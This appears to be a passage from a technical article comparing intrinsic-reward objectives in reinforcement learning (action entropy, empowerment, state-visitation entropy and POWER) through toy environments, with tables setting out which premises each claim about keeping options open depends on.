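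How an agent that maximizes action entropy behaves on this ring depends on how many actions the modeller gives each dead end. If each has six actions that do nothing, the uniform policy is optimal and leaves the ring after 1.5 steps on average. If each has only one action, the optimal policy takes an exit once in 266 steps at γ = 0.9, and about once in 3 × 10²⁹ steps at γ = 0.99.

### Why empowerment ignores dead buttons and noise

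Empowerment is a mutual information, so it excludes both the redundancy that inflates action entropy and the noise that inflates transition entropy. Kiefer describes it as combining the variety of the outcomes with the agent's control over them. If an agent has eight buttons that do nothing, all 3 bits of its action entropy are redundancy, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also 0 if the agent has a single button that sends it to one of four rooms at random, because all 2 bits of transition entropy are noise.

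Partial noise reduces empowerment without removing it. Suppose two doors lead to different rooms, but 10% of the time a door leads to the other door's room. The agent can still reach both rooms, and the uniform policy still has 1 bit of transition entropy, but empowerment falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Adding a copy of one of two working doors doesn't change empowerment. The copy lowers the transition entropy of the uniform policy, but empowerment uses the best distribution over actions, which still gives each destination probability 1/2.

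Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative β in their objective approximates empowerment because it penalizes unpredictable results. This penalty corrects for noise but not for redundant actions. Pressing any of the eight dead buttons has a perfectly predictable result, so the buttons still score 3 bits per step for any β. The approximation is therefore reasonable only if different actions lead to different states.

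Empowerment also has weaknesses. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with n, so researchers usually look only a few steps ahead. With nine moves, the five-step version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used involves up to 59,049 sequences per state, and it does not account for a door six steps away.

Average empowerment doesn't depend on whether the outcomes matter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a machine with two permanent modes. One reveals at startup whether an alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. The other keeps the display on and lets the agent choose which digit it shows. Every policy that maximizes average empowerment selects the mode that keeps the display on.

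### POWER and optimal policies for rewards

Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep a range of options available. The theorem applies to agents that act optimally for some reward, and "most" refers to reward functions. It does not cover the effect of adding an entropy bonus, so it is not evidence that entropy-maximizing agents also keep their options open.

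The two are easy to confuse because they can give the same numbers. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a room it can never leave, or right to a hub with exits to three such rooms. Each final room has a single action, and γ is close to 1. If each room's reward is an independent random draw, the best of the four final rooms is on the right with probability 3/4, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

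An agent that maximizes action entropy also goes right 3/4 of the time, because three of the four paths go right. An agent that maximizes state-visitation entropy does too, because it spends a quarter of its time in each final room. Small changes to the environment make the three agents behave differently.

| Environment | Action entropy: how often the agent goes right | State-visitation entropy: how often the agent goes right | Share of reward functions for which right is optimal |
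|---|---|---|---|
| Original fork | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Eight dead buttons in the left room | Almost never | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Hub with one action, which leads to one of its three rooms at random | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Dead buttons don't change the reward the agent can obtain, so they affect only the agent that maximizes action entropy. If the hub sends the agent to one of its three rooms at random, visits still spread over all three, but the agent can no longer choose the best one. Going right then earns, on average, the mean of the three rooms' rewards, which is as likely to be below the left room's reward as above it. The hub's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as a dead end's, but the agent that maximizes state-visitation entropy goes right as often as before.

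An agent trained on a reward plus an entropy bonus may well keep its options open because of the reward. To find out what the bonus contributes, one can train one agent with the bonus and another without it, then compare how many states each can still reach at the end of a run.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Premises it needs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing action entropy keeps many action sequences available | Deterministic moves, and no reward that outweighs the bonus | A large enough reward leads the agent to a state with few actions |
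| Maximizing action entropy keeps many states within reach | States that lead to fewer places also offer fewer actions, or end the run | The agent prefers eight dead buttons to two working doors |
| Maximizing action entropy keeps the agent alive | Death leaves fewer actions than life, the agent looks far ahead, and the entropy of its actions is positive | The agent steps off the ledge one time in nine, or the robot falls over at once |
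| A causal entropic force pushes a system towards more possible futures | The noise or the effect of the walls differs from place to place | Path entropy is the same everywhere, so the force is zero |
| Maximizing state-visitation entropy keeps the agent out of dead ends | The measure applies within each run, and the run has no known end | The agent spends 80% of its time in dead ends |
| High empowerment means useful options | The outcomes that matter are within n steps, and the agent's control extends to them | The agent chooses to control a digit on a display |
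| The agent seeks states with high POWER | It acts optimally for a reward, in an environment with the right symmetries | An entropy bonus alone can favour dead buttons or a random hub |
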